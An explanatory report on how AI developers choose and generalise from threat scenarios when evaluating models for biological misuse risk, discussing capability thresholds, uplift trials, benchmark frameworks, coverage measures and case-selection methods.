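# Whether One Threat Scenario Can Represent a Family of Biological Misuse Scenarios in AI Capability Evaluations

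## Background: threat scenarios and tests of biological capability

AI developers and government institutes run capability evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or can help a person do. Some of these tests are meant to show whether a model could help someone cause mass harm with biological weapons, early enough for the developer to add safeguards. People could attempt such harm in many ways, with different skills, materials and aims, and no evaluator can test them all realistically. Evaluators therefore test a few cases in depth and reason from those to the rest.

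One example, from April 2026, is Anthropic's assessment of how far its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, would help with known biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates, but without expertise in bioweapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for one demanding piece of virology. Some worked with the new model, some with an older one and some with the internet alone. Anthropic called the task "representative of the type of highly specialized knowledge needed" for work with catastrophic agents, and it listed the trial as evidence on known biological weapons as a class. Anthropic also used other evidence, but this was the only biology test in the document that compared people who had a model with people who had none, so its judgement depended heavily on a single task.

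### Terms

A threat scenario is a specific case of misuse that states who acts, with what resources, using which kind of biological agent and route, and towards what harm. A threat model is a broader account of how a kind of actor could cause harm with a model's help, and it covers many threat scenarios. For example, "someone with a science degree uses a chatbot to produce a known weapon" is a threat model. It becomes a threat scenario only once someone specifies the agent, equipment, money, time and intended scale, and each combination of these is a different scenario.

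The scenario family is the set of threat scenarios an evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about. It may be as wide as a whole threat model or much narrower. Representativeness is how well a result on the tested scenario supports a conclusion about the rest of the family. A test that represents a narrow family well can therefore be a poor representative of a wider one.

Uplift is how much the model improves a person's performance compared with a stated baseline, and it can vary considerably with the baseline chosen. Suppose people score 30 points on a task with the tools of some years ago, 40 with today's internet, and 55 with the model. The uplift is then 25 points over the older tools and 15 over today's internet.

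A proxy task is a safer or cheaper task that evaluators test in place of the harmful one. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two that OpenAI reported in November 2026. In one, by Sequitur Research, the model carried out simulated laboratory work on three benign organisms. In the other, an internal OpenAI test named EUREKA-Bench, the model devised new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI treats the result as a proxy for the open-ended creativity that might lead to dangerous research. The simulation involves the same kind of work as the harmful task, but on different organisms. Because EUREKA-Bench shares only a general ability with the harmful task, linking its score to any particular threat scenario takes a longer argument. Anthropic's virology plan is also partly a proxy, since a written plan stands in for laboratory work.

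### Kinds of test and what they cost

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, sorts biosafety evaluations by method into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. It counts agent tasks as benchmarks, but their costs differ enough from those of plain questions to justify treating them separately.

Question benchmarks are sets of questions that a program can usually mark, so repeating one takes little effort. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of GPT-Rosalind-6, a life-sciences model that the company released to approved organisations in October 2026. On a test of hazardous knowledge, OpenAI took the model's most frequent answer from 32 attempts. Writing good questions takes the most work, especially when the answers must not already be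 in a model's training data. For Bio-Probe, another of the OpenAI tests that Turner describes, the company gathered 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics.

In an agent task, the model works through many steps by itself, using software tools. For one computational biology problem, Anthropic allowed each model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the units in which models read and write text), and ran eight attempts. These resources are modest, but the human comparison was harder to obtain. It came from Anthropic's partner, the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, which had tested 57 specialists on the same problem since 2018.

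In expert red teaming, specialists probe a model as an attacker might and judge how much it helps. For biology, Anthropic used more than a dozen experts, who rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (rare insight that a world-leading expert could give). Such experts are scarce, and their ratings rely on judgement. Several found that the model helps most where the user knows least, but one cautioned that this impression may partly reflect how hard it is to notice errors outside one's own field.

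An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who have no model or a different one. Of the available tests, it comes closest to measuring how much a model would help someone misuse biology, but it also takes the most skilled labour. In Anthropic's virology trial, 6 people had only the internet, 10 had the older model and 12 had Mythos Preview. At up to 16 hours each, testing one scenario took as much as 448 hours of work by trained biologists, not counting grading. Testing ten scenarios the same way would take up to 4,480 hours.

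Calendar time is also a constraint. Red teaming and uplift trials took so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot of the model, then used its automated tests to argue that the snapshot and the released version had comparable capabilities. Applying the most direct evidence to the released model therefore depended on the cheaper automated tests.

A developer that ran only inexpensive tests on many scenarios would miss some of what other methods measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) recommends benchmarks and representative laboratory tasks for a model's knowledge and its capacity for autonomous research, expert red teaming for its ability to generate or assess ideas, and uplift studies for the help it gives to non-experts. A broad set of question benchmarks would not measure the model's effect on people. Developers tend to cover many scenarios shallowly with automated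 tests and only one or two in depth.

### The thresholds that the tests serve

Developers run these tests largely to determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic, for example, has committed to maintaining at least the protections it calls ASL-3 for models that reach a chemical or biological threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists these protections as classifier guards, access controls and security controls. Evaluators "rule out" or "rule in" a capability when they have strong evidence that it is absent or present.

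The table lists the main thresholds. The Anthropic rows follow the wording in the Mythos Preview system card. The OpenAI rows follow the Frontier Model Forum's summary of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the last row comes from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Harm in question | Baseline |
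|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Known chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Tools available in 2023 |
| Anthropic CB-2 (April 2026) | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Novel weapons with potential for damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Tools available in 2023 |
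| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or no human at all | A highly dangerous novel threat, or the full production of a regulated or novel one by the model with connected equipment | None stated |
| Google CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale, "in reference scenarios" | No generative AI |

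Each row describes a family of scenarios, usually a very wide one. OpenAI's High level covers every known biological or chemical threat and everyone with a basic relevant background. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, objects that the wording leaves open whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The answer would change which scenarios matter, because the evaluator should worry about the most gifted novice on the easiest route if the share is very small, and about the typical novice if it is large.

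Anthropic had a similar difficulty with CB-2. It conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to the relevant actors just by making them more productive. It judged Mythos Preview against a stricter standard, roughly the help that continuous access to a world-leading expert would provide, and concluded that it fell short. Anthropic then revised the threshold in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 26 May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, paraphrases the new test as whether a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish. It also reports that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8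 July, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the updated threshold.

OpenAI's levels may change as well. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework. OpenAI was still using High and Critical on 30 October, when it rated GPT-Rosalind-6 as High for biological and chemical risk. The newest version of Google's framework on Google DeepMind's list is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026.

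Google's use of the term "reference scenario" bears most directly on whether one scenario can represent many. A reference scenario is one that a developer fixes in advance and uses to judge a capability threshold. The early 2025 version of Google's framework did not use the term. It referred to significant assistance to a low-resourced actor and a substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass casualty event. Version 3.1 uses the term twice, in uplift level 1 and in a new lower level that tracks significant but not severe harm. Google says that it has developed specific scenarios for each risk domain and that its evaluations test them. It does not publish the scenarios, how many there are or why it chose them, and the framework's glossary does not define the term.

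Withholding some details of a scenario is defensible, because a scenario detailed enough to test could also be detailed enough to misuse. But an outside reader who learns that a model gives no dangerous uplift "in reference scenarios" cannot tell how much of the threat that covers. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research institute GovAI similarly complains that Google does not explain what separates significant from severe harm in practice, and that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

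### Capability, outcome, risk and compute

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four kinds of threshold, including compute, risk and capability thresholds. A compute threshold limits the processing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold sets a numerical limit on the likelihood or severity of harm. Ideally, developers would measure risk directly, but it is hard to estimate reliably. A capability threshold falls between these two and names abilities that a threat scenario would require. This is the kind developers use most often for biology.

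Outcome-based thresholds are defined by how much the model would contribute to carrying out threat scenarios. This ties the test directly to a possible harm, but the Forum says that "comprehensive and realistic scenarios can be challenging to define and evaluate". It is hard to achieve both qualities because a realistic scenario needs detail, and each added detail excludes some other way events could go. A comprehensive set therefore needs many such scenarios, and each takes hundreds of hours of skilled work if evaluators test it by uplift trial.

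The kinds overlap in practice. Google, for example, calls its level a capability level but defines it by expected harm in scenarios. The Forum also says that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a biosafety threshold. It advises developers to combine several sources of evidence, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

### The inference in four links

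In an invented example with three abstract scenarios, A, B and C, an evaluator picks a task to represent A. People score 60 on the task with the model and 40 without it. The evaluator concludes that the model would help about as much in B and C, and therefore that it raises the risk of biological attack by some amount. This argument has four links, from scenario to task, from task to score, from score to the other scenarios, and from those scenarios to risk. If each link independently had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold would be about 41% (0.8⁴). If any link failed, the test would no longer be a reason to believe the conclusion, though the conclusion might still be true.

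A test task has to keep what makes the threat scenario hard. Anthropic's trial differed from its scenario in who took part, since CB-1 concerns people with basic technical backgrounds and the participants had doctorates. People with doctorates may need the model less than novices would, or they may be better able to use its output. This is a question of external validity, the extent to which a finding holds outside the people, tasks and conditions tested.

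A test score has to reflect a model's capability, but the scoring rule can change whether the score crosses a threshold. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% of questions correctly on the hazardous-knowledge test when refusals did not count as correct. OpenAI also computes a score that counts every refusal as correct, to allow for ability that safety training may hide. That score was 85.0%, above the indicative threshold of 80% for High capability.

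An evaluator who applies a score from one scenario to others relies on the tested scenario being representative. A natural starting point for judging this is coverage, the share of the capabilities needed in another scenario that the tested scenario also exercises. If tested scenario A exercises most of the capabilities that B requires but few of those that C requires, its score supports a conclusion about B far better than one about C. Anthropic uses the word "representative" to claim that results carry over to other scenarios for specialised knowledge, but that claim does not by itself establish that they carry over for the other things an attacker would need.

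Measuring uplift across a whole family of scenarios would still not give the probability of harm. Anthropic writes that how measured uplift translates into real-world risk depends on hands-on laboratory skill, operational constraints and the difficulty of acquiring materials, all of which remain hard to quantify. It adds that even a plan with a perfect score would leave a significant gap between the protocol and its execution.

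## How the family of scenarios is defined and how its members differ

A claim that one scenario represents others is unclear until the evaluator says which others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises people's scores by 20 points in scenario A, 18 in B and 2 in C. If the family consists of A and B, A represents it well, because assuming the same uplift in B would be off by only 2 points. If the family also includes C, assuming the same uplift there would be off by 18 points, even though the test of A hasn't changed.

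Anthropic's virology trial could represent only other virology plans by similarly trained biologists, or it could represent the much wider family of scenarios that the CB-1 threshold describes. The narrower claim is much easier to defend, but a decision about the threshold depends on the wider one.

### The main dimensions

Scenarios differ most obviously in who acts. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the evidence, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to use that information, and insiders can get around checks that would stop an outsider. States may gain less in relative terms because they are already highly capable, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1%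 to 3% and a state team's from 60% to 66%. The novice's chance triples while the state team's grows by only a tenth, but the state team gains 6 percentage points and the novice gains 2.

Uplift may not fall steadily as skill rises. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Trials that test only novices and experts could therefore leave out the group that gains most.

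The knowledge and equipment an actor needs depend on the broad class of agent, such as bacterium, virus or toxin, and on whether the agent is known or novel. With a known agent, an actor tries to repeat something that others have already done and often documented, while an actor pursuing a novel agent has to design it and then find out whether it works. Anthropic's two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, separate threats involving known agents from those involving novel ones.

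Scenarios also differ in the stage at which the actor needs help. In the studies Chan and colleagues review, models helped people much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. Chan and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately, and report uplift separately for each group of users. Both recommendations caution against using one task or one group of participants to represent the rest.

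The last main dimension is the scale of harm. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues treat whether an agent spreads from person to person as the most important distinction. An agent that does not spread this way can still hurt many people, but the harm is self-limiting. They recommend that evaluators prioritize pandemic-scale harm, partly because testing for every possible misuse would take too much effort.

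These dimensions depend on one another. A small group with little training will probably aim for something less sophisticated than a state would, so some combinations are much more plausible than others. If evaluators change the actor in a scenario, they may therefore also have to change the agent, the stage at which help matters and the likely harm.

### The Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework

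The dimensions describe how whole scenarios differ, but to compare two scenarios closely, an evaluator needs to know what work each involves. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, developed a method for dividing a biological threat into parts small enough to test. They object to benchmarks made up of long lists of unconnected questions, because a model might fail 75% of the questions and still answer the 25% that together give fairly complete instructions for one task. Its average score would then understate the risk.

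They make a similar point with two hypothetical models and 100 questions, sorted into ten sets that each measure a different aspect of risk. One model answers four questions correctly in every set, for a total of 40. The other answers every question correctly in five sets and none in the remaining five, for a total of 50. By total score, the second model seems somewhat more dangerous, but the totals don't show that the two models are good at very different things. Which model poses the greater risk depends on which aspects of risk the second model did well on.

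The framework has five levels. Categories are the broad domains of activity in a biological threat, elements are the components of a category, and tasks are specific activities that contribute to an element. Queries are questions an adversary might ask to complete a task, and prompts are the exact words an evaluator gives to a model. The 2025 paper covers the first four levels and leaves prompts to later papers.

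Ackerman and colleagues built these levels from the top down:

1. They drafted a set of categories and elements from earlier research and their own experience, and ten biosecurity experts reviewed it. The final version has 9 categories and 27 elements. The team called it a "schema" and avoided the usual word "chain", because the work can loop back on itself and follow alternative routes.
2. The same experts listed the tasks that each element involves. They left out tasks common to many kinds of terrorism and concentrated on requirements that should stay stable for at least five years. After the team had merged duplicates, 117 tasks remained.
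3. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote 2,991 queries, about 26 per task. The team removed those that were easy to answer without AI, unclear, repetitive or too general, which left 1,361.

The experts also labelled each task as essential or merely helpful, as technical, operational or both, and as applying in every situation or only for certain agents, objectives or routes. Tasks that apply in every situation are common to the whole family, so testing them in one scenario at least tests something that the other scenarios require. Scenarios differ in the tasks that depend on the agent or route. Ackerman and colleagues restrict the full task list to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint, so outside readers cannot count how many tasks are of each kind.

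An evaluator could accurately report different coverage for the same test scenario, depending on whether they count categories, elements or tasks. A scenario that exercises exactly one task in each category would cover all 9 categories (100%), 9 of the 27 elements (33%) and 9 of the 117 tasks (8%).

A simple average over all queries would also implicitly weight each category by the number of queries it contains. The largest category has 279 queries and the smallest has 30, so the largest would have about nine times as much influence on the score. Those counts reflect how many usable questions people wrote, not how much each category matters to an attack.

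#### Actors and operations

Ackerman and colleagues look beyond technical biology partly because the same answer can help one actor a great deal and be useless to another. They think existing benchmarks focus too much on sophisticated threats, since actors with little skill are more likely to attempt an attack, have more to gain from a model and can still do substantial harm. They therefore asked non-experts to write queries, and they plan a role-playing exercise in which participants of differing ability act as adversaries.

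However, this brings different actors into the framework only indirectly. The task labels show whether a task depends on the agent, objective or route, but not whether it depends on the actor's skill. To learn whether a result for a trained group also applies to a novice, an evaluator would have to work out separately which tasks the novice finds hard.

The other reason is that an attack takes planning, secrecy and other operational work, which interacts with the technical work. For example, a technical choice can change what an actor has to conceal, and an operational constraint can rule out a technical choice. The team also included decisions about whether to attempt an attack, since access to a model might make someone more confident of success. But they removed operational questions that apply to terrorism in general, leaving them for other benchmarks. A score based on the remaining queries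 would therefore miss some of the help a model could give a biological attacker, because that help would also be useful to other attackers.

#### What a bacterial pilot covers

The pilot covers only bacterial threats. Ackerman and colleagues expect to extend the approach to viruses and other agents. Much of the upper structure might well carry over, since actors have to make decisions and avoid detection whatever the agent, but the agent-specific tasks would need new work. Until then, a result from the pilot supports a conclusion only about a bacterial family, while OpenAI's High threshold, for example, covers all known biological and chemical threats. Combining a bacterial benchmark with Anthropic's virology trial would broaden the evidence, but it would not show that either result holds for the other class of agent.

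The pilot also leaves out language models connected to automated laboratories and AI systems built specifically for biological design. As far as the team knows, nobody involved has ever planned a biological attack, so the experts had to reason from past cases. The schema may therefore lack routes that a motivated attacker would find, and an evaluation that covers it covers the threat only as these experts understand it.

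### Combinations of actor, aim and capability

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines scenarios by an evaluation triplet of deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability, instead of a hierarchy of tasks. For biology, "environment" means the actor, with four tiers that run from groups with hundreds of researchers down to novices with less than undergraduate knowledge. "Threat source" means the aim, which is to obtain a known agent, make an existing one more harmful or develop a new one. The capability part covers six stages of the work at which a model might help.

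Four tiers, three aims and six stages make 72 combinations. Each combination still contains many scenarios, because tier, aim and stage do not separately specify the class of agent or the scale of harm. If an evaluator lists the combinations a test addresses, readers can easily see which ones it leaves out and ask about them.

Shanghai AI Lab tested only two broad capabilities, expert-level scientific knowledge and the troubleshooting of laboratory work. It left out others that it considered potentially significant, including autonomous biological research, because they had no standard benchmarks, so the part of the family it examined depended on which tests were available. It also tested models without human users. Its statements about which actors would gain from each capability came from hypotheses in earlier research, so the actor tiers describe where the results might apply, not conditions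 that it compared. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had entered its early-warning zone for biological and chemical risk, and it said that stronger claims would need detailed threat modelling.

Its results also suggest that "troubleshooting" may be too broad to count as one capability. On a benchmark where a model must find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 20.9%. On a multiple-choice benchmark about fixing protocols, DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9% and o4-mini scored 64.8%. The different formats may explain some of the reversal. Even so, an evaluator who used only one of these benchmarks to predict which of these 2025 models did better on the other would have been wrong.

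### Starting from capabilities

Pannu and colleagues recommend that evaluators assess capabilities instead of specific pathogens or threat scenarios. They note that biosecurity rules have often relied on lists of dangerous organisms. Lists make rules easy to follow, but they go out of date as technology changes and can give a false sense of security about anything not listed. A single chosen scenario has much the same weakness, because it is in effect a list with one entry. Pannu and colleagues also cite an earlier National Academies panel that thought it futile to predict exactly how future attackers would misuse biology.

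In the preprint of *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues also reject the question of whether an AI tool increases the risk of "bioweapons planning", because they consider it ambiguous, too narrow and hard to apply to anything other than language models. They aim their own proposal mainly at models trained on biological data, which an evaluator often cannot test by asking questions in ordinary language.

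If evaluators could measure every important capability directly, they would have less need for one scenario to represent another, because they could test capabilities 1 to 6 and then look up which scenarios require which. They would still need scenarios to decide which capabilities to test and how much each one matters. According to the preprint, the danger of a capability depends on how likely it is to lead to severe harm when combined with others. Judging that likelihood means considering scenarios in which the capabilities are combined. A list of capabilities also leaves out the actor, unless the evaluator adds one.

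Pannu and colleagues expect advances in different capabilities to "correlate to some degree", but say this needs further work. If the correlation were strong, a test could still provide evidence about a capability it didn't measure.

Pannu and colleagues also disagree with Ackerman and colleagues about which scenarios deserve attention first. Pannu and colleagues would begin with pandemic-scale harm because its consequences are so much larger. Ackerman and colleagues want evaluators to include less capable actors and simpler threats because such attempts are more likely. These positions define different families, and a scenario that represents one well may be a poor choice for the other. An evaluator who cares about expected harm has to consider both likelihood and severity, so testing only one family seems hard to justify.

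### Differences between biological design tasks

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) gives a concrete case in which members of an apparently single family differed sharply. A committee assessed specialised AI tools for biological design on three broad tasks: designing individual molecules such as toxins, modifying an existing pathogen to make it more harmful, and designing a new virus from scratch. Its findings ran roughly opposite to the scale of harm:

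| Broad design task | What AI tools could do in early 2025 | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual molecules | Design and redesign them | Probably local |
| Changes to an existing pathogen | Model some very specific features, limited by scarce data and biological complexity | Potentially epidemic or pandemic |
| A wholly new virus | Nothing, with no suitable training data known to exist | Potentially epidemic or pandemic |

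Evaluators who tested only molecule design would have found a real capability and might have concluded that AI tools were already useful for the whole family. If they had tested only the design of a new virus, they would have found no capability and might have missed the help that the tools could already give with smaller-scale harm.

The National Academies called these tasks "representative problems" and chose them in response to a concern about transmissible, epidemic-scale threats. Yet the committee concluded that harm from designed molecules would probably stay local. The molecule design task is useful as the simple end of a range of difficulty, but readers can learn little from it about the large-scale threats that prompted the study. The committee reported each task separately, so readers can see this difference, which a single combined score would have hidden.

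The committee also found that the tools helped mainly with generating ideas and designs, and did not necessarily make it easier to produce a design physically. It recommended basing evaluations on threat models that consider how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what the actor needs and how far others could limit the harm. Capability tests seldom include the last factor, though two scenarios that are equally hard to carry out may differ greatly in how well public health services could respond.

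Some of the findings about what AI can do are now dated. Chan and colleagues report that researchers have since used AI models to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. They also report that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that was then validated by experiment. They treat predicting what a molecule does, designing a working molecule, designing a working organism and designing a harmful one as distinct achievements. On this view, the new result shows progress in designing working organisms but leaves open how much progress AI has made toward designing harmful ones.

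### Measuring coverage

Once an evaluator has listed the capabilities that each scenario in the family requires, coverage is simple to calculate. In this invented example, the evaluator tested scenario A, which requires capabilities 1, 2, 3 and 4. Scenario C requires capabilities 1, 2 and 5. The test of A exercises two of those three, so its coverage of C is 67%. The table shows A's coverage of four other scenarios under four ways of counting.

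| Scenario | Capabilities needed | Counted equally | Grouped as 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 | Grouped as 1–2, 3 with 6, 4 with 5 | Weighted by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 1, 2, 5 | 67% | 50% | 100% | 25% |
| D | 3, 6 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 20% |
| E | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 80% | 67% | 100% | 50% |

Coverage depends on which scenario is tested. A test of scenario A covers every capability that B requires, but a test of B would cover only three of the four that A requires, or 75%. Coverage also depends on which scenarios the family includes. A's average coverage of the other members is 90% if they are B and E, and 58% if they are C and D.

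The two grouped columns define capability more coarsely, each merging the six capabilities into three pairs. Coverage depends heavily on which capabilities are paired. When capabilities 5 and 6 are paired with each other, A's coverage of C falls to 50%. When 5 is paired with 4 and 6 with 3, A appears to cover every scenario completely, although nobody has tested capability 5 or 6. An evaluator might create pairs like these without meaning to mislead, for instance by treating two different laboratory skills as "laboratory work".

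Finer definitions can have the opposite effect. Suppose capability 2 is really two distinct skills, one that A and B need and another that C needs. A then shares only capability 1 with C, so A's coverage of C drops from 67% to 33%. No level of detail is correct for every purpose, but a sensible test of a definition is whether people or models that do well on one part of a capability also tend to do well on the other parts.

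Counting every capability equally treats a trivial step the same as the hardest one, although an attempt is more likely to fail at the hardest. The last column addresses this by weighting capabilities by difficulty. It gives capabilities 1 and 2 a weight of 1 each, capabilities 3 and 4 a weight of 2 each, capability 5 a weight of 6 and capability 6 a weight of 8. Scenario C then has a total weight of 8, of which A covers 2, or 25%. If the untested capabilities were the easy ones, weighting would raise A's coverage instead. With a weight of 4 for each of capabilities 1 to 4 and a weight of 1 for each of capabilities 5 and 6, A would cover 89% of C.

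Difficulty also depends on the actor. Capability 5 might deserve a weight of 6 for a novice, while a well-equipped team might find it no harder than capabilities 1 and 2. A's coverage of C is then 25% for the novice and 67% for the team, although both need the same capabilities. An evaluator should therefore calculate weighted coverage separately for each kind of actor and publish the definitions and weights along with the percentages. Experts have to supply the weights and may disagree about them.

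Even a careful calculation of coverage leaves out how capabilities fit together. Scenario E needs everything in A plus capability 5, so a test of A covers 80% of E if each capability counts equally. But if the hardest part of E is making capability 5 work with capability 3, a test of A doesn't measure that difficulty at all, and the 80% figure greatly overstates how well A represents E.

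## How a representative scenario is chosen

An evaluator who can calculate coverage still has to decide which scenario to test. Political scientists face a similar problem when they want to learn about countries in general but have time to study only one or two closely. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, describe seven ways to choose cases, mainly for researchers who want to explain causes. An evaluator who measures uplift is also measuring a causal effect, but then wants to predict its size in untested scenarios, so the paper's advice applies to threat scenarios only by analogy.

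Seawright and Gerring accept that researchers often choose cases for practical reasons such as time, money, expertise and access. These reasons don't explain why the chosen case represents the rest better than a different one would, so researchers should check afterwards how it compares with them. This requires knowing what the other cases are. Gisselquist, in *Paired comparison and theory development considerations for case selection*, calls such knowledge "a big assumption" for subjects such as protests and new political parties, which are hard to observe and delimit. The assumption is bigger for threat scenarios, because most have never happened and anyone planning one would hide it.

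An evaluator could draw scenarios at random, but small random samples are unreliable. Seawright and Gerring simulated 500 samples of 1,000 cases and 500 samples of five cases from a population with an average of 0.5. The sample averages had a standard deviation of about 0.009 for the large samples and about 0.128 for the small ones. Random sampling can still beat the alternatives, even when it is unreliable. *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods* simulated nine ways of choosing cases to estimate causal effects, and random sampling generally did better than most, as did choosing varied cases and choosing influential ones, whose results would most change the overall finding. Random selection also prevents evaluators from picking a scenario that suits the conclusion they hope for, but they still need a list of scenarios to draw from.

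In practice, evaluators choose scenarios deliberately, and might test the typical scenario, the worst credible one, the easiest route to serious harm, a bottleneck that many scenarios share, or a set chosen for variety. The table applies these rules to the five invented scenarios from the coverage example. Each scenario's difficulty is the sum of the weights assigned to its capabilities in that example. The harm figures are also invented, and any harm of 40 or more counts as serious.

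| Scenario | Capabilities needed | Difficulty | Harm | Rule that leads to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 50 | Easiest route to serious harm |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 5 | None |
| C | 1, 2, 5 | 8 | 60 | Typical case, by difficulty |
| D | 3, 6 | 10 | 200 | Worst credible case; varied set (with E) |
| E | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 12 | 100 | Varied set (with D) |

An evaluator looking for a shared bottleneck would test capability 3, which every scenario except C requires, instead of a whole scenario.

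### The typical case

To find a typical case, an evaluator needs to know how the whole family is distributed on whatever matters for the conclusion. Scenario C is typical in difficulty, where the average is 8, but E is closest to the average harm of 83. C is also the only scenario that doesn't need capability 3, and its difficulty score doesn't reflect this. Seawright and Gerring similarly warn that a case can match a statistical model's prediction exactly and still be atypical in important respects if the model leaves something out.

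Testing a typical scenario indicates how much a model usually helps. This is useful for comparing a model with its successor, but much less useful for deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold, because a single scenario with high uplift could be enough to justify stronger safeguards. Suppose a model's uplift in five scenarios is 2, 3, 3, 4 and 40 points. A test of a typical scenario would show about 3 points, which is accurate for four of the five but misses the 40-point uplift that matters most to the threshold decision.

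When Anthropic called its virology task representative, it claimed that the task is typical of specialised knowledge work with catastrophic agents. To check this, a reader would need to know what other work of this kind requires and how hard the virology task is by comparison.

### The worst credible case

Seawright and Gerring call a case extreme if it is far from the average on some dimension. In their data on democracy in 1995, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were the most extreme countries. They consider such cases useful for exploring a subject, as long as the researcher keeps the other cases in mind and doesn't treat the extreme one as representative.

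Nuclear security uses extreme cases for a different purpose. A regulator writes a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that a nuclear site must withstand, including their numbers, weapons, skills and any help from an insider. Operators design their defences to meet it, and in the United States mock attackers test those defences. The description limits the attackers' capabilities but largely leaves their plan open, so it covers a family of attacks.

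A regulator must know what attackers could do and how much damage would follow, and decide which threats are too remote to include. That decision is partly about cost. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has described its design basis threat as the largest threat that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office criticised the Commission's process for revising it because some changes appeared to reflect what the industry thought feasible to defend against. An AI developer that defines its own worst credible case has a similar conflict of interest, since a more demanding case may oblige it to add safeguards.

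A model that fails at the most harmful scenario in a family may still succeed at others, because the most harmful scenario is often also one of the hardest. In the example, a model that supplied only capabilities 1 to 4 would fail at D, the most harmful scenario, but could complete A, which is also serious. Failure at D would therefore provide little evidence about easier scenarios, although success would show that the worst outcome in the family was within reach. Testing the worst case supports a broader conclusion about a defence, since a site that can stop ten well-equipped attackers can probably stop five.

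Anthropic says it focuses mainly on chemical and biological risks "with the largest consequences". For its biological red teaming, it asked experts to explore events significantly worse than COVID-19. For regulatory purposes, however, its definition of catastrophic risk includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people. Many scenarios lie between those two levels, and some may need much less skill than the ones the experts explored. Anthropic used the experts' ratings from this exercise as evidence about both of its biological thresholds. If the model helped with the extreme scenarios, that would suggest it could help with simpler ones that need the same knowledge, but a failure to help would be much weaker evidence about the lower threshold.

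### The easiest route to serious harm

An evaluator can instead set a minimum level of harm and test the easiest scenario that reaches it. To do this, the evaluator has to rank scenarios by how difficult they are for a particular actor. If the ranking is right and the actor can't succeed at the easiest scenario even with the model's help, the actor is unlikely to succeed at a harder one. This approach is closest to Seawright and Gerring's influential-case method, because the result for the easiest scenario could change the conclusion about the whole family. They note that influential cases are typically not representative.

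Which scenario is easiest can change once the actor has the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 5% chance of success in scenario A and a 1% chance in C, and that the model raises these to 6% and 10%. A is the easiest route without the model, but testing it would show an uplift of only 1 percentage point, compared with 9 points for C, the easiest route with the model. To choose C in advance, the evaluator would need to know where the model helps most, which is what the evaluation is meant to measure. A few inexpensive tests on several candidate routes could reduce this problem.

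Google uses similar reasoning to set its thresholds. It analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines a critical capability level as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model must have to cause that harm. This definition leaves out skills that would make an attack more impressive but are not needed to cause the harm.

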